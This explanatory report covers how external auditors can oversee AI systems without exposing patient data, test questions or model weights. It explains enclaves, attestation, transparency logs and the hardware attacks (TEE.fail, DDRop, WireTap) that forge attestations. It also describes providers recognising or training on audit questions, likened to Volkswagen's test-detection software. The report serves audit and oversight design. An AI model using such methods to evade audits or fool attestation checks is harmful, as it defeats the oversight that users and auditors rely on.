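# How outside auditors can oversee an AI system without exposing content to its operator

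## Who must be kept from seeing what?

An external audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the company behind it, by people independent of that company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains all get more of this scrutiny than AI does. A large language model usually runs on computers its owner controls, and whatever customers or auditors type into it normally passes through those computers as readable text. To learn how the system treats real people, an auditor may need their private conversations, and testing it with secret questions instead means sending those questions to the company being tested. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed ways around these problems that use special hardware, cryptography, automated monitoring, law and the division of powers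 between institutions.

### A hospital, an assistant and an auditor

A hospital doctor might send a patient's notes to an assistant on an AI company's servers and ask which painkiller the patient can tolerate with failing kidneys. An outside auditor has to find out whether the assistant ever gives dangerous advice.

The example is invented, but it is close to a real case. In September 2026 OpenAI and Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, launched a link that lets clinicians query patient records through ChatGPT. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, OpenAI and its physician partners tested it on 27 clinical uses and collected 4,363 ratings, in which the physicians judged 99.1% of responses safe. In the other ratings, about 40, the response was not judged safe. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, which is the reason for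 wanting an outside auditor.

Six parties have something at stake. In the example one company is both developer and operator; elsewhere these can be two firms.

| Party | What it holds | What it wants hidden |
|---|---|---|
| User (the hospital and its patients) | Notes, questions, replies | All of these, from anyone with no part in the patient's care |
| Developer (trained the model) | The weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), training data, methods, safeguards | Weights and methods from rivals and thieves; safeguards from people who would get round them |
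| Operator (hosts and runs the assistant) | The software around the model, the logs, every prompt that arrives | Its code, and sometimes which model version it is serving |
| Cloud host (owns the machines) | Physical control of the servers | Its security arrangements and its other customers' data |
| Chip maker | The processor design and the secret keys inside each chip | Both |
| Auditor | Test questions, scoring rules, draft findings | Questions and rules, from the operator, at least until the test is over |

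The cloud host is easy to forget. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reviews research on running models so that the host can see neither the user's input nor the provider's weights. That research mostly deals with two parties, a user and a provider. The grant paper concerns a public agency that scores applications with a model. The agency must also keep its scoring rubric secret from applicants, and may want to keep it from the model's provider as well. The hospital's auditor is in much the same position as the agency.

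### Three problems that people often confuse

The problem of hiding users' content from the operator arises in live use. A hospital can sometimes avoid it by running the model itself. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that ran Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on machines inside its own network. Over five months, 1,028 staff held 14,910 conversations with it, with no outside operator to read them. This approach limits the hospital to models whose owners release the weights. The hospital also still needs oversight. Voluntary feedback from clinicians dropped once the tool became routine, and Yuksel concluded that automated monitoring had to supplement it.

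Auditors need to hide their test questions from the operator even when no patient is involved. An operator that has seen the questions can train the model on them, so that the score rises while the advice to doctors stays as dangerous as before. It can also treat the questions differently if it recognises them as they arrive. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) is about this kind of provider, and starts from the fact that providers control access to the systems auditors want to examine.

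Hiding the operator's weights and code from the auditor is the problem companies raise most often. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training a leading commercial model at tens of millions of dollars, and a stolen copy of the weights is worth about as much to the thief as the original is to the owner. National security is another reason to keep weights from leaking.

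Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved or make them worse. If an auditor inspects the weights in a locked room under a confidentiality agreement, this protects the company's property but does nothing for the patients' privacy. If the operator cannot read any prompts, the auditor's questions are hidden too, provided they look like a customer's. But then the operator's safety staff cannot see when the assistant tells a doctor to give ten times the right dose.

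### Testing, monitoring and checking a company

The word "audit" covers several activities, which put different secrets at risk. Brundage and colleagues use *verification* to mean checking whether a specific claim is true, and *evaluation* to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. They use *audit* to mean a systematic, evidence-based process that can include both and that ends in some degree of assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

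Testing a model means giving it prepared questions and scoring its replies. The auditor can use invented patients, so the secrets at risk are the auditor's test questions and the company's model weights. Monitoring live use means watching what the assistant tells real doctors, which constantly puts patients' notes at risk. Checking a company's practices means reading its records, interviewing staff and looking at how it decides what to release, much of which doesn't involve prompts.

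None of these can replace the others. A good test result describes one version of a model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. Monitoring catches such changes, but only in the traffic it covers. And a company can have a well-tested model and still protect its customers' data poorly.

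### Why a promise is not enough

The usual protection for users' content today is a promise that staff will look at it only for certain reasons. Reports from September 2026 show how much reading such a promise can allow. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. The purpose was routine, to make the chatbot flatter less and not talk as if it were a person. A reviewer summarizes what the user wanted, then scores several versions of the reply from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. Reviewers do not see usernames, but they do see a summary of the user's past dealings with ChatGPT, which can include personal context and sometimes a location. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read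 by humans to improve responses* noted that this work is separate from the manual checks for users who may be about to hurt someone, so a person may read a chat for either purpose.

OpenAI says that a program called Privacy Filter first removes personal details. The filter is a small language model that labels eight kinds of text (people's names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords) so that software can blank them out. OpenAI reports that the released version has 98% recall on a public benchmark, meaning that it caught 98% of the items it should have caught. OpenAI uses a further-trained version internally but gives no figure for it alongside this one.

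Two misses in a hundred add up over many conversations, but a bigger gap is that none of the filter's headings covers a diagnosis or an occupation. A note about a small town's only organist, who has a rare blood disease, might contain nothing on the list and still identify the patient to anyone who lives nearby. Lawyers writing for Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) made the general point that a sentence with no obvious identifier can identify a person when read with the text around it. The filter does use context, unlike older pattern-matching tools, but OpenAI says it is "not an anonymization tool" and recommends human review in medical work. That recommendation is circular for the hospital, because a person would have to read the notes to catch what the filter misses.

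None of this shows that OpenAI broke a contract. OpenAI says on its help page that authorised staff and outside service providers may read consumer content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or improve the models unless the user has opted out. It logs this access and asks people not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. By default it does not use content from its healthcare and business workspaces to improve its models, so the hospital's official account should fall outside Project Lily. But if a doctor pastes a note into a personal account, the setting that allows this use is on by default, and switching it off does not protect earlier conversations, International Business Times reported. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive,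 and nearly half had discussed health topics in them.

*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that journalists asked OpenAI where it had told users about human review. OpenAI did not answer until after their story was published, when it pointed to a help page. Two users have since filed a proposed class action (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Other companies also use human readers. Anthropic does so for users who switch the option on, Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats, and Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on some projects may see certain personal information.

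A contract gives the hospital a claim only after the company breaks it, and only if the hospital finds out. The hospital cannot tell from outside whether the company is keeping its word. People who never signed the contract may also seek the stored conversations. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times demanded 20 million private ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI publicly resisted the demand.

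When auditors test a model through the operator's own interface, the operator can in principle also see everything they do. Some companies offer certain customers zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts or replies, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify it. Test-makers therefore limit what operators can see. For example, the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, let OpenAI's o3 model attempt only a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private one.

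### Hashes, keys and commitments

The technical alternatives to a promise rely on a few tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns any input, from a single word to a terabyte of model weights, into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma in a patient's note gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the note from the string or to make two files that share a string, so a person who holds only the hash can later confirm that a file is the right one.

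An encryption key is a long number used to scramble text or make it readable again. Many systems use keys in pairs: anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The holder can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. Encryption protects the hospital's notes on the way to the AI company and on the company's disks, because only someone with the right key can read them. But an ordinary model computes on readable text, so the operator's machine has to decrypt the notes before the assistant can answer. One attempt to solve this problem is to decrypt them inside an enclave, a sealed area of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read.

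A commitment is a hash that someone publishes now to prove something later. The auditor writes 500 questions, publishes their hash, runs the test and then releases the questions. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the auditor did not swap in harder questions halfway through. If the secret is easy to guess, such as a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", an outsider could hash both words and compare, so the auditor adds a long random number before hashing and reveals it at the end. Operators can also publish a hash of the weights they submit for testing, which identifies the file the auditor tested but does not prove that the hospital's doctors are using the same file a month later.

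### Releasing only the agreed answer

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the wider aim *structured transparency*. A system has it to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns that a bag is safe but nothing else about its contents. In the hospital's case, the auditor might learn that 12 of 10,000 answers about medication were dangerous, without reading any notes.

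Controlling who sees what is hard in ordinary life for three reasons. Anyone who receives a copy of information can do as they like with it. Information also comes in bundles, so a doorman who needs only your age sees the name and address on your driver's licence too. The traditional solution is a trusted overseer who sees everything and reports a little, but then someone has to check what the overseer does.

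Trask and colleagues break the task into five parts, which fit the hospital fairly well. *Input privacy* means that a party can process information without reading it, as the postal service does with a sealed letter. The operator would run the model on notes it cannot see. *Output privacy* prevents the recipient from inferring the inputs from the result. A count of bad answers about one very rare disease could point to one patient, so the auditor should get coarser figures. *Input verification* assures the auditor that the answers under review came from the live assistant. *Output verification* assures the auditor that the agreed program produced the count and that the count is correct. *Flow governance* determines who can change the arrangement, which keeps the operator from quietly narrowing the question or the auditor from quietly asking for the full text.

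Privacy and verification normally conflict. A tax auditor, for example, has to go through the payments to find fraud. The paper's most important claim for auditing is that cryptography can reduce this conflict by letting an auditor run a targeted test, get proof that it ran properly and learn only the result. In 2020 this was still mostly a prospect, and the paper acknowledged that the field lacked general-purpose software for widespread use. It also left open which results should be released, which matters because a company could process its users' data in perfect secrecy and then use the results to manipulate them.

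*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* extends the idea to outside scrutiny of AI, and a 2023 pilot used a simple version of it. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds such software, worked with the French video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers wrote their analysis code on mock data and submitted it with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real records. Without seeing the real data, the researchers found that the recommendation algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. However, Dailymotion saw the whole test beforehand and could have refused it.

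### Privacy on both sides

Bucknall and colleagues object to this lopsidedness. Let P be the set of things a party wants to keep private and R the set of things it needs from the other party. They define a privacy problem as an overlap between P(owner) and R(evaluator), or between P(evaluator) and R(owner). When both pairs overlap, there is a *mutual privacy problem*.

The first overlap is that evaluators want access to model internals, training data and a version of the model without safeguards, all of which owners want to guard. The second is less obvious, because an owner doesn't really need to read the test questions. But the owner does need assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds and handling secrets carefully, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the evaluator work, which exposes the questions.

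The paper uses the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show why that matters. Software in the cars used steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect the official test, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. The paper suggests that Volkswagen could not have written software that recognised the test so precisely if it had known the procedure in less detail. That is a guess about Volkswagen, but the comparison probably understates the problem for AI. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place without needing software to detect it, and it controls the system throughout, whereas Volkswagen's cars were in their owners' possession.

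There are two decent arguments for letting the owner see the tests. The first is that secret tests can be bad without outsiders being able to tell. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, with secrecy kept for the subjects that need it. The second is that owners know their models best. After an early outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour had it known more about their approach. Evaluators could instead be given more information about the model, though they would sometimes rediscover what the owner already knew. That seems right for a test whose result has to convince outsiders, but less clearly right for one meant to help the developer fix things.

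Their definition includes two parties, which is enough for testing a model with invented patients. Monitoring the hospital's live use adds a third, the real patients. The operator has no right to disclose the patients' notes and the auditor has no right to read them, yet whether an answer was dangerous often depends on what the notes said.

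## How can hardware hide data from the company that runs it?

*OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, points out that the operator of an ordinary server can read the hospital's notes because it controls both the hardware and the software. If the operator rents its machines, the cloud host can also inspect their memory or study the traffic going in and out.

An enclave takes some of that control away, even from an administrator with full rights over the machine. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written programs. Private AI services mostly use a *confidential virtual machine*, a whole virtual computer that runs inside an enclave and can run ordinary programs. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX.

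### Starting the machine

Suppose the hospital's assistant runs in a confidential virtual machine. The protection begins with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which reports using an enclave to test one of Google's Gemini models, describes how the chip derives a private signing key from these numbers. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. On AMD's processors, the signing key also depends on the version of the firmware, the chip's built-in software, so a machine with outdated firmware cannot pass as an updated one.

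When the virtual machine starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the machine writes to memory. The operator's software still allocates memory and disk space, but anyone who copies that memory gets encrypted data. The chip destroys the key when the machine stops.

As the software loads, the chip takes a *measurement*, which is a hash of that software. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the model. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes such a chain in a working product. The chip hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up settings. That software holds the expected hash of the remaining system files, including a program that checks the application. If the operator adds a program that copies notes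 to a disk, one of the hashes changes. This works only for the parts that the designers measured, and reviewers have found gaps.

The operator can watch the whole start-up because no patient's data has arrived yet. Meta lets the virtual machine send out unrestricted logs at this stage. Once the machine has created the key it will use to communicate with users, it closes the logging channel and cannot reopen it.

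### Following the hospital's note

The doctor now asks about the painkiller. Before sending the question, the hospital's software sends the service a *nonce*, a random number that it will never use again. The operator sees the hospital's network address and the time.

Inside the virtual machine, a small program creates a new pair of keys and passes a hash of the public key and the nonce to the chip. The chip adds the measurements and firmware versions, then signs the result to produce a report called the *attestation*. The operator can read the report on its way to the hospital, but any change would break the signature. The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old report. Without it, someone who had extracted the private key from an earlier enclave could replay that enclave's report and impersonate it from an unprotected server.

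The hospital's software then traces the report's signature back to the chip maker, looks for its own nonce, rejects firmware below a set version and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. If any check fails, the software sends no notes, and the operator learns only that the connection failed.

If everything matches, the hospital's software uses the enclave's public key to set up an encrypted channel and sends the notes through it. The operator can see how much data passes and when, but it cannot read the notes because the private key exists only inside the enclave.

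The company can protect its model weights with the same check. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes how. The operator stores the weights encrypted, and a separate key server holds the key. The enclave sends its attestation to the key server. If the attestation passes, the server encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back, so nobody who intercepts it can use it.

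The processor then decrypts the notes and runs the model. The operator can see how busy the machine is and the pattern in which it uses memory, and attackers have sometimes worked out secrets from such traces. The operator also sees information the software deliberately releases so that engineers can keep the service running. Meta's system exports counts, readings such as processor load and GPU temperature, and only those log messages that match an approved list. The filter is part of the measured software, so Meta cannot loosen it without changing the measurement.

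Web search exposes more to the operator. When WhatsApp's model needs current information, it writes a query of up to 100 characters, which goes to Meta's ordinary servers as readable text. Meta says it does not link the query to the user's identity, and users can turn search off. If the hospital's assistant worked this way, the query "safe painkiller severe kidney failure" would leave the enclave. That query is harmless, but one that named a very rare disease might not be.

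The reply returns through the encrypted channel, and the operator sees its size. A *stateless* service then discards the notes and the reply. An operator that never had readable text and kept no copy would have no old conversations to give to a litigant such as The New York Times, even if a court ordered it to.

A hospital does not have to write the checking software itself. The AI company Cohere has a separate Intel service examine the evidence for its encrypted product, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. This is convenient, but the customer relies on Intel's verdict. In the scheme that Trask and colleagues describe, each participant runs the check itself.

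### What a matching fingerprint proves

A matching measurement proves that the machine loaded specific software, but not that the software keeps data private. A program that sent every note to the operator would also have a valid measurement.

Someone outside the company therefore has to be able to read the source code. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still accepts remote logins. The chip could sign an accurate report, and an administrator could then log in and change the program. Designers of private systems remove remote login, keyboards and screens, and restrict what the software can send out.

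But the machine runs a compiled program, which might not have been built from the source code the auditor read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who breaks into the build environment could add a back door. Whoever controls the build could do the same. A *reproducible build* lets outsiders check for this, because anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, and so the same measurement. One honest person can expose a mismatch by rebuilding the program and publishing the result.

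Outsiders cannot rebuild the chip's firmware because its source code is closed, so they have to trust AMD or Intel for that layer. But every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator cannot use it to single out one hospital. Gloria Z notes that fully reproducible builds are still unusual for the software that runs above the firmware. A common substitute is to have a trusted outside service, such as GitHub's, build the program and sign a statement of what it built.

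Even with readable code and a reproducible build, the operator could show inspectors a clean version and tell the hospital's software to accept an altered one. A *transparency log* makes this harder. It is a public or shared record that the operator can add to but nobody can secretly delete from, and the hospital's software refuses any version whose hash is missing from it. The operator can still release a malicious version, but it has to list that version where researchers may find it. They might find it only after it has exposed the notes, so the log is mainly a deterrent.

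The log's strength depends on how it works and who keeps it. Many such logs link their entries with hashes, so anyone with an old copy can detect a later deletion. In WhatsApp's simpler log, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, numbers, timestamps and signs each entry, so outsiders rely more on Cloudflare's honesty than they would with a linked log. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours and gives each version an expiry date, so that the operator cannot go back to old software with a known security flaw.

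Serving everyone the same software is not enough if the operator can choose which machine a user reaches. An insider who had physically tampered with one server could send the hospital's requests there. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* calls the remedy *non-targetability*, meaning that an attacker should not be able to target particular users without attacking the system broadly. WhatsApp sends the first contact through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the user's network address. The phone also presents an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running genuine WhatsApp software without identifying its owner. Meta's system then picks a machine without knowing who is asking. Some later traffic reveals the address, but only after the machine has been chosen. A medical service with twenty hospitals as customers would hide each one much less well than WhatsApp, which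 has an enormous number of users.

### From the processor to the GPU

Large models run on GPUs or similar accelerators, which are separate chips with their own memory. An enclave that covered only the main processor would leave the notes readable on the way to the GPU.

NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential mode for hiding data from its operator. The GPU measures its own firmware and signs a report of the measurements, which the virtual machine compares with reference values from NVIDIA. In WhatsApp's system, the virtual machine shuts down if the measurements don't match. Otherwise it sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU, which disables the debugging connections and performance counters that might leak data. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, so Meta relies on the way NVIDIA packages the memory with the chip, which makes the memory hard to tap.

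If an accelerator has no such mode, the server's hardware can allow only the enclave to access it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that this method is "not airtight", because data travels unencrypted between the enclave and the accelerator.

The largest models can also be too big for one accelerator's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put them at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters in 2025. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* gives the memory of Google's recent TPU 8t accelerator as 216 gigabytes, so a model of that size would need at least five of them for its parameters alone, and more memory for conversations.

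Those chips constantly exchange intermediate results, from which an eavesdropper might reconstruct the notes. On the H100's generation of GPUs, the NVLink connections between chips carry these results unencrypted. Meta's defence is that the links are very fast and nobody sells equipment to tap them. This is reasonable protection against a rogue technician, but weaker against an operator that owns the machines and can afford to build a tap. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation supports encrypted links. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left connections between accelerators out of their design paper.

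A model may also run across several servers. The hospital's software then checks only the machine that receives its request, and that machine checks the others using rules in its measured code. WhatsApp works this way, and Google describes similar checks between the machines in its private AI service.

Published figures for the slowdown are low. Citing work from 2023, Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from confidential computing at less than 5% on the type of machine they used, which had one H100. Google claims almost no slowdown for the TPU 8tx, a system announced in late 2026, though TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished. Neither figure establishes the slowdown for a model spread over many GPUs. Most of the arithmetic inside a GPU runs at normal speed, and the extra work comes mainly when data moves between chips, so encrypting more links should slow the system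 more.

Privacy rules can also slow a service down in ways these figures leave out. WhatsApp's system stores no working memory between requests, so the phone resends the conversation each time and the model has to process it from the start.

### Systems in service

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. It ran on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version, and said users' devices would send data only to servers running publicly listed software. Willison (2024) singled this out as the system's most unusual promise.

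Outsiders can inspect much of Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual environment where they can run the server software. It also describes the source code they can read for selected parts, including the attestation code and the log filter. Apple pays for reports of flaws, and Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that earned its finder $150,000. Apple also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the provisioning system.

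Trask and colleagues' main argument for enclaves is that a cloud host and a chip maker would have to collude to break the protection. That argument does not apply to Apple's original system, because Apple designs the chips, runs the servers and writes the software. Its users depend instead on researchers catching Apple if it publishes bad software, and on Apple's hardware working as described.

Apple split that trust between vendors in June 2026, when it began to extend the service to Google's data centres. The new machines use Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the attestation for any component that could leak users' data relies on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor could not fake it. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system and promises to publish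 all the binaries. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that the two companies also built open-source host software that outsiders can inspect.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought. Google could not comply by quietly installing different software, because Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Physical tampering in Google's own buildings is harder to rule out. The service began as a preview, and Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer and publish an updated security guide later in the year.

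WhatsApp's Private Processing uses AMD processors and H100 GPUs for tasks such as summarising unread messages. Meta gives eligible researchers the programs that run on its servers to test under near-real conditions. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the design and implementation, including attestation, GPU settings and logs.

Meta keeps two kinds of item private, the models and the system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message). These matter most to an auditor interested in behaviour, because they largely determine what the assistant tells people. The log contains their hashes, so an auditor can tell from them that Meta changed a model, but not what the change did.

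Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on sensitive data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the service uses an AMD-based enclave together with Google's own TPU accelerators. Google says the protection on the TPUs is comparable to that of a typical enclave. Google both designs and runs these accelerators, so the designer is also the operator, as in Apple's original system. NCC Group (2025) used ten consultants and 100 person-days to review the service, but the review did not cover the AMD platform.

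In September 2026 Google published a tamper-proof public record of its server software, which users' devices will be able to check before sending data, according to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). Google also plans to let Private AI Compute, which is currently stateless, remember things between sessions. It would store these memories encrypted on its servers and leave the keys on users' devices. Google says it could not read the memories.

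### Anthropic's design

Anthropic published its plans for a similar system in June 2025. The design keeps most of the software that runs the model outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine, where it decrypts the data, passes it to the accelerator and encrypts the results. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and a secure build server has then signed. A key server releases the decryption keys after verifying what the loader's virtual machine is running.

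The published design would not completely hide the hospital's notes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a request first reaches a server that decrypts it, prepares it for the model and encrypts it again. Anthropic says securing that server is equally important but does not describe how it would do this. It also planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines, because ways to share encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established.

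Anthropic said the work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict what features might follow. InfoQ reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 came with mandatory 30-day data retention on Amazon's Bedrock service, whereas a stateless enclave would keep no data after processing a request.

Anthropic was exploring arrangements in which other parties check the trusted code and run their own key servers, which could matter a great deal for outside oversight. An independent body could hold one of the keys needed to read the hospital's notes without ever needing to see the notes itself. The operator then could not switch to unapproved software and keep reading new requests.

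### The same check for an auditor

The hospital's software checks the service before sending any patient data, so an auditor can run the same check without access to that data. The auditor connects to the service, sends a nonce and compares the signed report with the log and with code the auditor has read and rebuilt. Gloria Z suggests that a company could let an auditor request attestations from all its deployments. The auditor would learn which software handles the patients' notes and could confirm from the code that staff cannot read them.

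Attestation can also link a tested model to the one in live use, which a published hash cannot do alone. If the attestation covers the hash of the weights, the auditor can check that the machine responding to it has loaded the tested file. Attestation can likewise cover rules written into the software. Gloria Z gives the example of code that passes every request through a safety filter and records a summary of each run. An auditor who has read that code can use the attestation to confirm that the machine loaded it, but needs separate tests to judge whether the filter catches dangerous medical advice.

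The auditor should connect by the same anonymous route as the customers, or the operator could send the auditor to a machine kept for inspections. Even then, the attestation covers only the machines that respond to the auditor, and the operator might be running others without the filter.

Users can also give auditors evidence from real requests. WhatsApp lets them turn on reports that record the attestation and Cloudflare's signature for the machines that handled their data. The reports also contain the user's messages, but an auditor doesn't need those to check the signatures, so a user could remove them before sharing a report.

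## How can the hardware protection fail?

Every check the hospital's software makes relies on the chip keeping its keys secret and measuring the right things. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD's version assumes a hostile hypervisor, which is the host's program for running virtual machines. The hypervisor can pause a confidential virtual machine, move it and control every device it uses, but it should not be able to read the patient's notes or change them unnoticed. Since 2025 researchers have defeated this protection several times, sometimes with cheap circuit boards and sometimes with software alone.

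### Tampering with the memory

A server's memory sits on modules that plug into the motherboard. The processor encrypts whatever a confidential virtual machine stores there. But someone who slips a small circuit board called an *interposer* between a module and its socket can watch the encrypted traffic, or interfere with it, while the machine runs.

Strong encryption would make most of this harmless, but server chips use a weaker kind. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the move from personal computers to servers, when Intel raised the amount of memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The server version always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same scrambled text, so an eavesdropper can build a dictionary of scrambled values and look up secrets in it. It also lacks *freshness*, meaning the processor can decrypt the data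 it reads back but cannot check whether that data is the latest version.

Four attacks exploit these weaknesses. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and today's cloud servers use DDR5. SGX is Intel's older kind of enclave, which protects a single program.

| Attack | Memory | Protection broken | Cost of parts | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Up to $1,000 | The key that signs attestations |
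| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on Intel, other secret keys on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | On TDX, another customer's memory and forged measurements |

The two DDR4 attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, cost between $50 and $1,000 to carry out, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, puts the cost of that attack at the bottom of that range. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* explains that an attacker with the key stolen through WireTap can pass off any machine as genuine Intel hardware.

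TEE.fail showed that the protection can also fail on current servers. Chuang and colleagues took the attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update, which let them sign a report for any software on any machine. They also presented an NVIDIA GPU's attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran an unprotected chatbot interface that still passed the checks. A hospital that connected to such a service would see valid signatures and send its notes. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment would cost around $170,000.

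*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes the newest attack. It uses a circuit board that drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker has prepared. On Intel TDX, the researchers switched another customer's virtual machine into a debugging mode, copied its memory as readable text and then put everything back. They also gave a machine with a back door the measurement of a trusted one, and it passed attestation. The effect on AMD's chips is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

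The chip makers respond that they never promised to stop physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD ruled out a fix for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position, and Chuang and colleagues report that no update can change the memory encryption in Intel's existing chips. NVIDIA acknowledged the finding, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD has occasionally gone beyond its promises. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that also required physical access.

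Intel suggests using a stronger integrity mode on its newer processors to defend against attacks like Battering RAM. Even with that mode on, an attacker with DDRop could still forge the measurement of a machine with a back door, which would be enough to get the hospital's notes. Intel also advises customers to find out who physically controls the machines they trust.

That advice is sensible for an ordinary cloud customer, who mostly worries about intruders, other customers and the occasional rogue technician. It does little for the hospital if the AI company owns the building, because the company the hospital is trying not to trust then has physical access to the servers. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manufacturers do exclude physical access in their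 documents, but many providers of services built on their chips tell users that they need not trust the operator.

Most proposed remedies establish where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes pairing each attestation with a cloud provider's signed statement that the machine is in its data centre. Under *TEE Anchor* (2026), organisations would vouch for particular machines. Chuang and colleagues also mention lists of approved processors, which would make a key from any other chip useless. These remedies all help when the AI company rents its servers. If it owns them, it would be vouching for itself, so an outsider would have to control the locks and cameras or inspect the machines without warning.

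### Breaking in through software

Other attacks don't require physical access to the server. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a flaw that let a host run its own code inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. AMD rated it medium severity and released its main fixes in July and October 2025. Tom's Hardware reported another attack, Fabricked, which exploited the way AMD's chips route memory traffic as they start. It worked every time, giving a malicious host full access to protected memory and letting it forge attestations.

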